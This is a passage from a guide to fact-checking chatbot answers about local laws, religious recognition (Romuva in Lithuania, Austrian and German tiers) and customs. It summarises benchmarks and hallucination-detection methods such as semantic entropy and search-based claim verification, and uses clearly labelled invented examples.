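#### The exact provision

Section 176(1) is real too, but it deals with decisions by the state's Parole Authority, not missed court dates. If the authority has revoked a person's parole or intensive correction order (a sentence served in the community), and the person believes it relied on false, misleading or irrelevant information, they can apply to the Supreme Court. The lawyers classed the model's summary as a major error.

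That refutes the citation but not the claim about a warrant, because another act may well allow one. The checker should treat the two separately. A distinctive phrase can help find the right law. For example, "bail acknowledgment" leads to the state's Bail Act 2013. Sometimes the right rule is close to the cited one, as in the California example, where it was in the next subsection.

#### The version in force

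The relevant date is usually when the event happened, not when the claim is checked. For the Sydney defendant, it is the date of the court hearing. For a tenant, it may be when the lease began or when the landlord gave notice, depending on how the amending law treats existing tenancies.

Legislation websites often keep earlier versions of laws, which can explain a citation that doesn't match the current text. A legislature that inserts a new subsection may reletter the later ones, and the model may have learned the old letters. The checker could look at older versions of section 176 for the same reason, though an act about sentences is unlikely ever to have had a bail rule there.

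Reading the current text of a law isn't always enough. A temporary law, like Arizona's, can override a permanent rule for a few years. A court can also change the effect of a provision without changing its words, as happened with Pennsylvania's postal ballots. The checker should search for recent amendments and rulings, or check whether the responsible authority has published newer guidance.

#### Exceptions and conditions

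A general rule may have an exception several sections later, and a definition at the start of the act may exclude the person asking. The checker should read the definitions and any section the rule refers to, then compare them with the person's circumstances.

Chatbots often give legal advice without asking about those circumstances. For *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (2026), lawyers in fields including immigration, home foreclosure and personal injury reviewed chatbots' legal advice and found that the chatbots failed to ask for the facts needed to establish a claim or a possible defence. The checker then has to ask the person for the missing facts or state which facts the verdict assumes.

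The Sydney answer also has this problem. The model answered that the court could decide the case without the defendant, but that may depend on the charge and the stage the case has reached. A rule that allows a court to deal with a minor offence in someone's absence may not extend to a jury trial for a serious crime. The checker would need to know the charge, the court, and whether the "final court date" is for the trial or the sentence.

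#### Subordinate rules

Legislatures often leave the details of a law to ministers, agencies, courts or local councils. For example, a tenancy act may require a landlord to use an official form, while a regulation contains the form. Fees and time limits are often in such rules too, and can change without an amendment to the act.

Section 176(1), for example, requires people to apply "in accordance with rules of court". Someone who wanted to challenge a revoked parole order would need those rules as well as the act. The checker should also look for any regulations or court rules that go with the Bail Act in the case of the defendant who may flee.

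The notes on the Sydney answer would then have three entries. The claim that section 176(1) allows a warrant is refuted. The claim that the court can issue a warrant is unresolved until the checker reads the Bail Act, and the claim that the court can decide the case in the defendant's absence is unresolved until the checker knows the charge and the type of hearing.

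## Checking claims about religious recognition and local practice

Lithuania recognised Romuva, an association that practises an ancient Baltic pagan faith, in 1992, 1995 or 2024, depending on what "recognised" means. The first Romuva community registered with the state in 1992. Romuva became an official "non-traditional" religion in 1995, and in December 2024 parliament granted it a higher status called state recognition. Pranskevičiūtė-Amoson (2024), in *Is Romuva an Official Religion in Lithuania?*, published a month before that vote, explains that a group can count as an official religion in different ways. A chatbot could therefore cite a real event for any of the three years.

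The steps for checking a law still apply to claims like this, but the checker first has to work out which fact the question is about.

### Five facts behind one word

"A recognised religion" can refer to at least five things:

- *Constitutional status.* A constitution may establish a state religion or rule one out. Lithuania has none.
- *Legal status.* A religious body may have legal personality, which lets it own property and sign contracts in its own name. Many countries sort such bodies into tiers.
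- *Official categories.* A census form or an identity card may offer a fixed list of religions. People whose religion isn't on the list may have to accept another entry or a blank, so a card doesn't prove what its holder believes.
- *Permissions.* The law may allow a community's clergy to conduct valid marriages, or allow the community to teach in state schools.
- *Self-description.* People can follow a religion without joining any registered body, and may not use the state's name for it.

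A model can easily generate a false claim about one of these facts from information about another. For example, given a report that the Lithuanian parliament refused to recognise Romuva in 2023, a model might describe the group as illegal, although it had been a registered religion for 31 years.

Journalists merge these facts too. *Neo-pagans granted state recognition in Lithuania* (Skėrytė, 2024) reports that about 5,100 people identified with the old Baltic faith in Lithuania's 2011 census, up from 1,200 in 2001. Euronews (2021) reports roughly 5,000 "followers of Romuva" for the same year, which looks like the census figure attributed to one organisation. People can name the old faith on a census form without joining Romuva, so its membership may be smaller.

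### Austria: two tiers with similar names

Austria has two tiers of legal status for religious groups, and its education ministry, known in 2023 as BMBWF, publishes a list for each. *Anhang A* (2023) lists the "legally recognised churches and religious societies", such as the Catholic Church and its many branches. *Anhang B* (2023) lists the "state-registered religious confessional communities", which have legal personality under a 1998 law and include the Baháʼí and Hindu communities.

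If someone asks whether Austria recognises the Baháʼí faith, a good answer names the community's legal tier. A bare "yes" can mislead by suggesting the upper tier, and a bare "no" by suggesting that the community has no legal standing.

An organisation's name does not reliably indicate its tier. *Religionsgesellschaft* ("religious society") is the official term for members of the upper tier, but the Hindu body, *Hinduistische Religionsgesellschaft in Österreich*, is in the lower one. Two organisations from the same religion can also be in different tiers. The Islamic Religious Community in Austria is in the upper tier, while a separate Shia community is in the lower. A checker therefore needs an organisation's exact German name to check its status.

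The difference matters in schools. Diözese Innsbruck's *Durchführungsrichtlinie zum Religionsunterricht*, a guideline on religious instruction, distinguishes pupils by whether their community is on the first list, the second list or neither.

Being on neither list doesn't make a community illegal. A text from the Austrian Ministry of Defence describes religious communities that exist as ordinary associations under private law. It also mentions the Moravian Church, which gained legal recognition in 1880. That recognition was dormant when the text appeared because the church had no congregation left in Austria. The text is undated, so it isn't enough to establish the church's status today, but it shows that a state can recognise a religion that has no congregation in the country.

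### Germany: a status that each state grants

In Germany, a religious community can apply to become a *Körperschaft des öffentlichen Rechts*, or public-law corporation, and the states decide. According to guidance from the State of North Rhine-Westphalia (2017), the authorities must grant this status to any community that meets the conditions. The community's constitution and the number of its members must suggest that it will last, and it must respect the law.

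The guidance also corrects the belief, held by some organisations that apply, that they will be a "recognised religious community" only once they are a corporation. A model makes the same mistake if it finds that a community isn't a corporation and answers that Germany doesn't recognise it.

Each list covers only one state. *Kirchen, Religions- und weltanschauliche Gemeinschaften* (Bayerisches Staatsministerium für Unterricht und Kultus, 2009) covers Bavaria, so a community missing from it could still be a corporation in Hamburg. The date in the title is misleading because the ministry has amended the list since 2009, including in November 2022.

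### Lithuania: three tiers and a recent change

Lithuanian law sorts religions into three tiers: "traditional", state-recognised and all others. A community's size doesn't determine its tier. According to a Lithuanian government paper, the smallest traditional community, the Karaites, made up 0.01% of the population in 2011, or about 300 people. They count as traditional because of their long history in the country. Romuva, whose faith had many times more followers in the census, was then in the bottom tier.

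The same paper lists four communities in the middle tier: the Baptists, the Pentecostals, the Seventh-day Adventists and the New Apostolic Church. The list is now out of date because Romuva joined the tier after the paper appeared.

Lithuania's parliament, the Seimas, grants state recognition after the Justice Ministry gives an opinion. According to Lithuania Tribune, the conditions include support in society and teachings that don't conflict with law or morality. It also reports that the ministry considered Romuva a significant part of the country's cultural and religious life, but this opinion could not change Romuva's status without a vote of the Seimas.

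### The check in four steps

1. Decide which of the five facts the question is about.
2. Identify the body that decides it.
3. Find that body's current list, decision or ruling.
4. Find out whether practice matches it.

People who ask whether a religion is "recognised" rarely explain why they want to know, so it helps to first ask what they plan to do. Someone who wants to get married needs a different record from someone who wants to rent a hall in the community's name or put their religion on an identity card.

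### A Romuva wedding

Suppose that in December 2026 a couple ask a chatbot whether they can have a Romuva wedding in Lithuania next June. It answers:

> Romuva is not a recognised religion in Lithuania, because parliament refused to recognise it in 2023. It cannot register as a legal entity. A Romuva wedding has no legal effect, so you will also need a civil ceremony.

The answer is invented, but the events in the table below are real.

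The couple are asking whether Romuva's priests may conduct a legally valid marriage. In Lithuania, that permission comes with state recognition, which the Seimas grants. The next step is to find the Seimas's latest decision on Romuva.

| Date | Event | Did Romuva have state recognition afterwards? |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | The first Romuva community registers | No |
| 8 June 2021 | The European Court of Human Rights rules that the refusal to recognise Romuva violated its rights | No |
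| 7 December 2021 | A proposal to recognise Romuva wins a vote in the Seimas, 41 to 18 | No |
| 19 September 2023 | A new vote fails, with 48 in favour, 31 against and 30 abstentions | No |
| 12 December 2024 | The Seimas grants recognition, with 64 in favour, eight against and ten abstentions | Yes |

Several of these events could lead a hurried reader to the wrong answer. In 2021, the court found that the authorities had given no reasonable and objective justification for treating Romuva differently, according to the Institut für Weltanschauungsrecht's *EGMR*. Romuva won, but the court can't grant the status itself. The vote that December only moved the proposal forward. In 2023, more members voted for recognition than against it, but the proposal still failed, according to LRT's *Neo-pagans not granted state recognition in Lithuania* (2023).

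The best evidence for the change is the European Court of Human Rights' *Ancient Baltic Religious Association “Romuva” against Lithuania* (2025). The judges closed this second case because Romuva had withdrawn it. The association had told them that the Seimas granted it recognition on 12 December 2024.

Sources disagree on the date of the vote. The Polish law article *Odmowa uznania przez państwo litewskie neopogańskiej wspólnoty religijnej* (Nikołajew, 2026) gives 17 December, but Skėrytė's report of the vote appeared on the afternoon of the 12th, so the vote can't have taken place on the 17th. The difference doesn't affect a wedding in 2027, but it could matter to a couple who married that week. They would need the Seimas resolution and the date it took effect.

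The court's decision is from April 2025, so the checker should also make sure that nothing has changed since. If nothing has, the verdicts are as follows.

| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Parliament refused to recognise Romuva in 2023 | Supported |
| Romuva does not have state recognition | Refuted: outdated since December 2024 |
| Romuva cannot register as a legal entity | Refuted: wrong category, since its first community registered in 1992 |
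| A Romuva wedding has no legal effect | Refuted: outdated, since it now has the same effect as a civil marriage |
| The couple also need a civil ceremony | Unresolved until the registry office confirms what paperwork it requires |

Only the claim about 2023 is true, and it makes the false ones more convincing. A couple who looked it up would find several news reports that confirm it.

The last row of the table belongs to the fourth step, which is about practice. Skėrytė reports that recognition also brings social insurance for priests and an exemption from land tax. International IDEA's *Religious association receives long-awaited state recognition* (2024) also lists the rights to broadcast services and to provide religious education in schools. The right to provide religious education doesn't mean that any school offers Romuva classes, so a parent would have to ask the school.

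In *Lithuania’s neo-pagans to seek state support after getting recognition* (Skėrytė, 2024), Romuva's high priest, Jonas Vaiškūnas, points out that the law entitles every religious community with legal personality to state support for culture, education and charity. But he says "this law does not work" because a ministry circular limited the funding to traditional communities. Vaiškūnas has an interest in the matter, and a later minister may have replaced the circular, so a checker should ask the ministry for the current version. If he is right, a chatbot could quote the law correctly and still mislead Romuva's members into expecting a grant.

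### How often models get religious status wrong

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how often language models misstate a religion's legal status. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (2026) cites a recent survey that concluded that researchers have studied religion less than other categories of bias. The nearest evidence comes from tests of related subjects.

#### Persecution and asylum

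*Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) asked models which religious groups could reasonably argue for asylum in the United States. One question asks whether Catholics, Protestants or neither had the stronger case in 2014 because of persecution in Mexico, and the expected answer is Protestants.

The questions draw on 320 pairs of a religious group and a country, covering 105 countries and 41 religions. The researchers used a dataset that rates 36 forms of government discrimination against religious minorities. They counted a group as able to argue for asylum if at least two of these forms had the highest rating.

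The paper tests ten models from 2024 but gives their scores for the asylum questions only in a chart. It does report that GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9b rarely scored above 0.75 on its eight sets of questions, most of which aren't about religion. Guessing would score about 0.33.

Even exact scores would be weak evidence of legal status, because a government can register a religion and still harass its members, or leave an unregistered group alone. The answer key is also based on a threshold the researchers set, not on asylum judges' decisions.

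#### Minority experts in Bangladesh

In *Mod-Guide* (Das, Alam and colleagues, 2026), two experts from minority communities in Bangladesh, one Hindu and one Indigenous, reviewed GPT-4's responses to ten social media posts. The model had to judge whether each post was hurtful or culturally insensitive, once unaided and once with retrieval from explanations written by members of the Hindu community and the Chakma, the country's largest Indigenous minority.

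The Hindu expert, who has a qualification in scripture, considered most of the responses somewhat correct but found those without retrieval shallow. One response with retrieval cited a verse that was accurate in a literal translation, although Hindu traditions interpret it in different ways. The Indigenous expert objected when GPT-4 without retrieval identified nothing hurtful in a post that belittled people who want the army to leave the Chittagong Hill Tracts, where many Indigenous people live. The model failed to flag a vulgar insult to Indigenous women both with and without retrieval.

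The study doesn't report an error rate, and its sample of two experts and ten posts is too small to provide one. It also tested advice on moderating posts, not facts about registration. It is still useful to a checker because the experts noticed problems an outsider could easily have missed.

#### Islamic texts and rulings

In *Can LLMs Write Faithfully?*, Mushtaq, Naeem and colleagues (2025) had three systems write essays on 50 topics taken from the blogs of Islamic scholars. An AI judge with tools for looking up Quranic verses and other sources scored the 150 essays from 1 to 5. On Islamic accuracy, GPT-4o averaged 3.93, Ansari AI (a chatbot for Muslims) 3.68, and Fanar (a model from Qatar) 2.76. All three scored lower on citations, averaging 3.38, 3.32 and 1.82 respectively.

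A second AI judge, which compared the essays side by side, chose Ansari AI as the most accurate on 42 of the 50 topics, although GPT-4o had the higher average score from the first judge. One person reviewed the judges' work and changed nothing. Because the judges disagree about which system is more accurate, the scores are at best a rough guide. They also measure faithfulness to religious sources, which is unrelated to whether a government has registered a mosque.

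The right answer to a question about Islamic rules may also depend on which school of law a person follows. *Sacred or Synthetic?* (2025) tested models on rulings from each of the four main Sunni schools, which can differ on the same question. Accuracy varied between the schools, and every model did worse in Arabic than in English. A checker should ask which school the person follows and consult that school's texts or one of its scholars, since a ministry can't settle the question.

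#### A shared assumption about religion

*The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) tested four models on features of the world's writing systems, such as whether people use a script for religion. All four models gave the same wrong answer on 172 items. In 75 of these, they answered that a script had a religious use when, according to the reference data, it didn't. Questions about religion made up 10.6% of the test but 43.6% of the shared errors. This pattern could also affect questions about minority religions.

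The test was about scripts, so its result may not apply to other questions. But it is a reason to be careful when several chatbots agree that a little-known minority's custom is religious.

### How far a custom reaches

Official records can show whether a feast is a public holiday, but not whether shops close that day. No register covers customs such as who removes their shoes indoors or how much to give at a wedding. A model can describe such a custom correctly but attribute it to the wrong people, which is equivalent to answering a question for the wrong jurisdiction.

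*SCOPEBENCH* (Liang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 21 models know where a norm applies. Of its 3,323 norms, 2,348 belong to one of 49 countries. One example is the Chinese rule against sticking chopsticks upright in a bowl of rice. The other 975, such as the ban on torture, are meant to apply everywhere.

In the most realistic part of the test, the models judged whether statements about these norms were accurate. Every statement contained an error. Some attributed a custom to another country in the same region, some presented a local custom as a duty for everyone, and some presented a universal norm as the custom of one culture. The table shows the percentage of cases in which six of the models accepted the error or replaced it with a new one.

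| Model | Custom attributed to another country | Local custom presented as universal | Universal norm presented as local | All statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 44.1 | 5.7 | 49.0 | 29.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.4 | 5.1 | 47.6 | 31.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 52.7 | 4.2 | 52.0 | 32.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58.0 | 7.1 | 72.7 | 39.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 59.9 | 10.2 | 74.2 | 41.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 70.9 | 16.9 | 86.5 | 51.2 |

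The models were good at detecting that a local custom doesn't bind everyone, but much worse at detecting that a custom belonged to a different country. Placing a custom in the wrong country is the error that matters most to someone checking a claim about local practice.

Those figures may be too high, however. Liang and colleagues drew the "wrong" country from the same region as the right one, and customs often cross borders, so some of the supposedly false statements may have been true. The rates for universal norms probably also overstate the harm. A statement that one culture forbids torture is misleading if it implies that others allow it, but a visitor who believed it wouldn't do anything wrong there.

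GPT-5.5 both wrote the false statements and graded the responses. Its grades matched human graders' in 87% of 200 cases, and two other AI judges ranked the models in nearly the same order.

The wording of a question also made a large difference. When the researchers asked whether a norm was universal or specific to one culture, six models from the Llama and Mistral families were right at least 97% of the time. When they asked about four countries one at a time, the same models linked 29% to 33% of the local norms to at least one wrong country, so they could evidently classify a custom as local and still accept the wrong place for it. They also mishandled 40% to 42% of the false statements.

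Claude Opus 4.7 had the opposite problem, failing to link 57% of the local norms to the country they came from. The figure is this high partly because the question asked whether a norm was "specifically tied" to the country rather than a general expectation in most others. "No" is a reasonable answer for a custom that many countries share.

Anyone who uses a chatbot to look into a local custom should ask the question in more than one way and still confirm the answer with people who live in the area.

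The test also can't measure how well models know the customs of a particular town or ethnic group, because it assigns each local norm to a whole country. It is only in English, and its coverage is uneven, with 388 local norms for Indonesia and three for Australia.

### Asking people who live there

The Public Holidays Act confirmed that the Feast of the Two Rivers is a holiday in Kestria, the invented country from the earlier example. Suppose the nursing student plans to visit a friend in the town of Port Varn during the feast, and a chatbot tells her every shop there will be closed. She needs to know whether to bring food. The act might require shops to close, but only people in Port Varn know whether they do.

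#### Whom to ask

One informant isn't enough, because people tend to describe the habits of their own family or neighbourhood as those of the whole town. The checker could ask a shopkeeper, a bus driver and someone who doesn't belong to the church that celebrates the feast. Three friends of the same age from the same congregation would be little better than one. There is no correct number of informants, but it makes sense to continue until new ones stop mentioning exceptions.

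The notes should describe each informant as well as the answer. When Liang and colleagues surveyed people to collect norms, they asked how long each person had lived in the country and whether they belonged to its mainstream culture or to an ethnic or regional subculture. Both questions take seconds, and the answers can explain a disagreement later. Das and colleagues also asked about caste, because earlier research had found that Hindus' experiences differ by caste. Most of their Hindu participants came from disadvantaged castes, so their explanations may differ from those that members of dominant castes would give.

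People from a minority are the best source on its customs, but they may not want to discuss them in public. Das and colleagues used private Facebook and WhatsApp groups, a method that other researchers have used where people fear stigma or isolation. Participants could respond to one another, which helped draw out explanations. When checking a fact, it is better to speak to people separately first, so that the most confident person doesn't influence the rest.

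#### What to ask

People asked "Do the shops close for the feast?" may repeat the rule instead of describing what happens. A question about a particular recent occasion works better, such as "Where did you buy food on the day of the feast this year?" If the informant was away or can't remember, that is useful to know too. The interviewer can then ask whether the day was typical.

Das and colleagues also asked for concrete cases. Over about a month, 22 participants contributed 132 examples of insensitive speech, many of them actual posts, and explained what was wrong with them. A general question about what offends Hindus or Chakmas would probably have produced vaguer answers that outsiders would have found harder to check.

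As with questions to an institution, the checker shouldn't suggest an answer. The reviewers for *SCOPEBENCH* saw a proposed label for each norm before voting on it. They were unanimous on 97.4% of the norms that stayed in the test, but some of that agreement may have come from seeing the label.

#### What to do when people disagree

Liang and colleagues dropped 1,022 of their 4,345 candidate norms (23.5%) because fewer than two of the three reviewers confirmed the label. Many of the dropped norms concerned hospitality, respect for family, and religious food rules. Removing them makes sense in a test that needs one right answer per question, but a checker should keep such cases because a newcomer could easily give offence by getting these customs wrong.

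The researchers kept 85 norms on which the reviewers split two to one, marked them as borderline, and published every vote so that others can see where the doubt lies. A checker can likewise record who said what. This is more useful than noting only that two of three people said yes, because the third person may be describing a different part of town.

In Port Varn, the shopkeeper says everything was closed on the feast this year. The bus driver bought bread near the harbour that afternoon. A resident from another church says the family groceries by the harbour always open after lunch, but the supermarkets in the centre stay shut all day. The shopkeeper works in the centre and spent the feast at home.

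"Most shops close" would summarize these answers fairly, but it wouldn't help the student find food. The checker instead writes, "Centre: closed all day. Harbour: some family groceries open after lunch. Three informants, feast of 2026." This note refutes the claim that every shop closes and shows the student where she can probably buy food.

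## Automatic checks by repeated sampling, web search and trained detectors

Software can do some of the checking when there are too many chatbot answers, say 10,000, to write to a registrar or interview three residents about each one. It can ask a model the same question many times, compare each claim with text from the web, or examine the numbers the model computes as it answers. Each method misses some errors, and the errors typical of answers about local institutions are among the hardest to catch.

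### Asking the same question many times

A language model generates text with some randomness, so the same question can produce different answers. The answers should agree when the training text covered the fact well, and will probably vary when it didn't.

*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) turned this idea into a check that needs neither outside documents nor access to the model's internals. It collected one main answer and 20 more answers to the same prompt. In one version, a language model then judged whether each of the 20 supported each sentence of the main answer, with "yes" counting as 0 and "no" as 1. Each sentence's score is the average of these values, so a score near 1 means that almost none of the other answers support it.

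Manakul and colleagues tested the method on 238 Wikipedia-style passages written by GPT-3. Human annotators found inaccuracies in 73% of the 1,908 sentences. The method identified false sentences better than GPT-3's own token probabilities did. But the researchers took their subjects from the longest fifth of the articles in their collection to avoid very obscure ones, so the result may not carry over to a small provincial college.

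#### Semantic entropy

Answers can differ in wording and still agree, as "14 days" and "two weeks" do. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, therefore sort the answers into groups by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a second language model judges. *Semantic entropy* then measures how widely the answers spread over the groups:

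*semantic entropy = −Σ p ln p*

Here, *p* is the share of answers in one group, and the sum covers all groups. This is the simpler of two versions. The other weights answers by the probabilities the model gave them, which chatbot users often can't see. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two perform about equally well.

In the invented country of Kestria, Ostrel University has no Port Varn campus. Suppose a checker turns off web search and asks a chatbot ten times where that campus is.

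| Meaning of the answer | Number of answers | *p* | −*p* ln *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| On Harbour Road | 5 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| On Mill Street | 3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| There is no such campus | 2 | 0.2 | 0.32 |
| Total | 10 | 1.0 | 1.03 |

The semantic entropy is 1.03. It would be 0 if all ten answers had the same meaning and 2.30 if they had ten different meanings. A program that compared only wording would also give 2.30 if the chatbot named the same street in ten different sentences. The score is a warning that the chatbot may be wrong on this question, but it doesn't show which answer is right, and in this case the right answer is the least common one.

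Researchers usually grade such methods by *AUROC*, the probability that a method gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy averaged 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy based on wording. The models tested, such as Llama 2, are now obsolete.

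The grouping can go wrong. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, the program separated "1 October 1998" from "1998" and raised a false alarm. OATML's *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), a blog post from the same Oxford research group, describes the opposite mistake, in which the program treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as equivalent when only one was correct. A legal check could fail in the same way by grouping "five days" with "five business days", Arizona's current and former deadlines for postal voters.

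OATML estimates that the method takes roughly ten times the computing of a single answer and considers about five samples enough. A person can do the same by hand, starting a new chat each time because a chatbot may repeat an earlier answer in the same chat.

#### Repeated answers about the law

In their tests of legal answers, Curran and colleagues counted how many of the ten responses to each question matched the most common one word for word. They report a rank correlation of −0.89 between this count and the error rate, and −0.94 for major errors. A value of −1 would mean the error rate fell at every step as agreement rose.

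The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because Curran and colleagues seem to have calculated it from the error rates at the ten levels of agreement. The significance levels they give fit ten data points, not 900. The correlation shows that error rates fall fairly steadily as agreement rises, but not how many of the unanimous answers were wrong. For GPT-4o alone, it was −0.60, which could be due to chance. Varying answers are still a good reason to check a legal claim first.

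### Why a stable wrong answer passes

Suppose the checker now asks the chatbot ten times how many days a Kestrian student has to withdraw for a full refund. The right answer is 14 days, but all ten responses give 30 days, which is the neighbouring country's rule. The semantic entropy is 0, the same as for ten correct answers.

This can happen if thousands of documents mention the neighbour's rule and only a few mention Kestria's. The model then gives "30 days" a high probability every time. Repeating the question measures how strongly the model favours an answer, but doesn't show where that answer applies. An outdated rule can pass the check for the same reason, because people may have written about it for 20 years and about its replacement for only two months.

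Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, which they call *confabulations*. Farquhar told the University of Oxford (2024): "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that."

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured the problem on trivia and science questions. They called an error self-consistent if 15 further samples all had the same meaning as the original wrong answer. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 for errors that varied, but only 0.36 to 0.54 for self-consistent ones. The low scores almost follow from the definition, since the researchers selected those errors for their stability. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied, but about as many self-consistent ones or slightly more. Repeated sampling may therefore catch a smaller share of errors as models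 improve.

Estimates of how many errors recur across repeated runs depend on which errors the researchers count. In *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026), a small Llama model gave identical output in all ten runs for about 12% of its hallucinations. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examines a class of high-confidence errors, more than 68% of which persisted through ten runs.

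Common misconceptions are probably the closest parallel to wrong-jurisdiction answers, because in both cases a lot of text supports the wrong answer. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that semantic entropy reached only 0.58 on a test of such misconceptions.

#### Asking a second model or about a second country

Another model may not make the same error. Tan and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same one in only 9.6% of cases. In the test on Colombian law, by contrast, models mostly chose the same wrong option. That test was multiple-choice, which leaves few ways to be wrong, while Tan and colleagues let the models answer freely.

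Models can also give the same wrong answer to an open-ended question. Most of the chatbots in the American voting study gave Arizona's old deadline. Agreement between models is therefore weak evidence that an answer is correct, though disagreement is still a useful warning.

How many answers a check flags also depends on what the models have to agree on. The three models that Curran and colleagues tested all cited the same law in about 40% of cases, but the same provision in only 8%. A program that required agreement on the provision would flag nearly every answer, including many correct ones.

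To look for an answer from the wrong jurisdiction, the checker can ask the chatbot the same question about the neighbouring country. If it gives 30 days for both, it may have applied one country's rule to the other. Neighbouring countries often share rules, so a match is a reason to look up the law rather than proof of an error.

### Checking each claim against retrieved text

A program can also split an answer into claims and look for evidence about each. FActScore (Min and colleagues, 2023) did this for biographies and reported the share of claims that Wikipedia supported. Wikipedia covers few village bylaws, so a local answer might score low only because Wikipedia has no article on the subject.

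In 2024, researchers led by Google DeepMind replaced Wikipedia with Google Search in a system called SAFE. It works in five steps:

1. A language model splits the answer into claims.
2. It rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone.
3. It drops claims that aren't relevant to the question.
4. It searches the web for each remaining claim, often several times, and reads the results.
5. It decides whether the results support the claim.

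These steps resemble the manual procedure, but SAFE does not check who has the authority to decide the matter. It may mark the claim that Ostrel has a campus in Port Varn as supported if the claim appears on a travel website and three blogs.

Several later systems, such as *CREDENCE* and *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, focus on splitting the text well, but that doesn't help when the evidence comes from the wrong place. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* avoids this problem by using the British government's own answers as its reference. For most local questions, someone would first have to find the official answer.

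### Whether web search removes local errors

If models make local errors because they learned too little about a place, web search should help. LocalBench, which tests models on questions about American counties, included two models both with and without search. Gao and colleagues report how often each model answered and how often it was right, from which the percentage of wrong answers can be calculated. The table shows the results for the narrative questions, which come from local news and Reddit, on the assumption that a model got no credit for declining to answer.

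| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5 | 47.5 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 56.8 | 34.9 | 8.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 47.0 | 53.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 with search | 35.6 | 57.3 | 7.1 |

Search raised Gemini's accuracy by only 4.3 percentage points, but the share of wrong answers fell by 12.6 points because Gemini also declined to answer more often. The accuracy gain therefore understates the benefit for someone worried about false statements. The paper's figure of 13.6 points for the accuracy gain compares Gemini 2.5 Pro with search to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model, without it.

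GPT-4.1 became less accurate, and refusals don't fully explain the drop, since its share of wrong answers also rose. The test's design may explain part of the drop. Many of the questions were based on news articles from 2020 and 2021, so a search could return a newer fact that didn't match the answer key. Gao and colleagues also limited answers to 256 tokens, which may have cut off some longer ones.

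On numerical questions, search raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 6.2% to 15.5% and left Gemini's at 12.8%. An answer counted as correct if it was within 2% of the reference figure. Most of these figures come from official statistics, which shows that publishing a number online doesn't ensure that a model with search will find it. A model could also have found the right table, but for the wrong year.

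#### Legal research tools

Tools built for lawyers search collections of cases and statutes instead of the open web. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested such tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters and found that they hallucinated in 17% to 33% of responses. The hallucinations included answers that cited a real source for a claim it didn't support. The products have changed since, so current error rates may differ, but the test shows that a model can misread what it retrieves even from a good collection.

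#### The broadcasters' study

In the European Broadcasting Union's 2025 study, journalists from 18 countries graded answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity without knowing which assistant had produced them. According to DW's *AI chatbots fail at accurate news, major study reveals* (2025), 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem. Serious sourcing problems affected 31% of answers. Gemini did worst, with significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers.

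The problem rates were similar across languages and countries, despite the evidence that models know less about some places. This may be because the broadcasters asked about widely reported subjects, such as the Ukraine minerals deal and whether Donald Trump could run for a third term. A search could find plenty of news coverage of these stories in many languages. The similar rates are therefore weak evidence of how well models answer questions about a tenancy rule that only one town's website explains. In the American voting study, where the questions were about local rules, every chatbot did worse in Spanish.

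### When the right page doesn't turn up

Evidence about a claim may not be online, or search engines may not have indexed it. A program that finds nothing about a claim should report "unresolved". If it can report only "supported" or "not supported", a reader may take "not supported" to mean "false".

A test by the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact shows how much models' answers depend on whether a good web page exists. From February 2026, its staff asked Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT about claims just before publishing articles on those claims, and again afterwards. They found 39 major errors in the first five months. One Gemini model invented statements by the City of York Council about flag displays. Grok wrongly treated a Manchester City Council lease notice as proof that preparations for a government office had begun before a by-election.

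Once the articles were online, some of the models corrected themselves and cited the articles, while others repeated the error. Grok corrected a false quotation attributed to New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, and then denied that he was the mayor.

Full Fact doesn't report how many questions it asked, so the 39 errors don't give an error rate. OpenAI objected that the test used a developers' interface instead of the ordinary ChatGPT service. Google made a similar objection and added that the Gemini models were out of date. These objections bear on how often ordinary users see such errors, but not on the reason for asking twice. There will probably never be a fact-checking article that corrects a chatbot's errors about a minor bylaw.

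An automatic check can fail even when the official page exists, because many small authorities publish bylaws as scanned images that software must convert to text. The conversion can turn a 1 into a 7 or lose the columns of a fee table, and the language model then compares the claim with the faulty text. If the verdict depends on a number, a person checking the claim should open the scan before accepting it.

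Old pages can also cause the program to make errors. Suppose Kestria's ministry still hosts a 2025 leaflet on the old 1,200-crown fee cap. The leaflet is official and matches the chatbot's answer, so the program marks the outdated claim as supported. To avoid this, the program needs the date on which the claim has to be true and a way to determine when each document applied.

The right page may also rank below others. A search for student refunds could return ten pages from the larger neighbouring country before Kestria's regulations, especially if the two share a language. Adding the country's name to each claim helps, as does limiting the search to the authority's website. Better still, a person can find the official document once and give it to the program, which can then check thousands of answers against it.

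### Detectors trained on a model's internal signals

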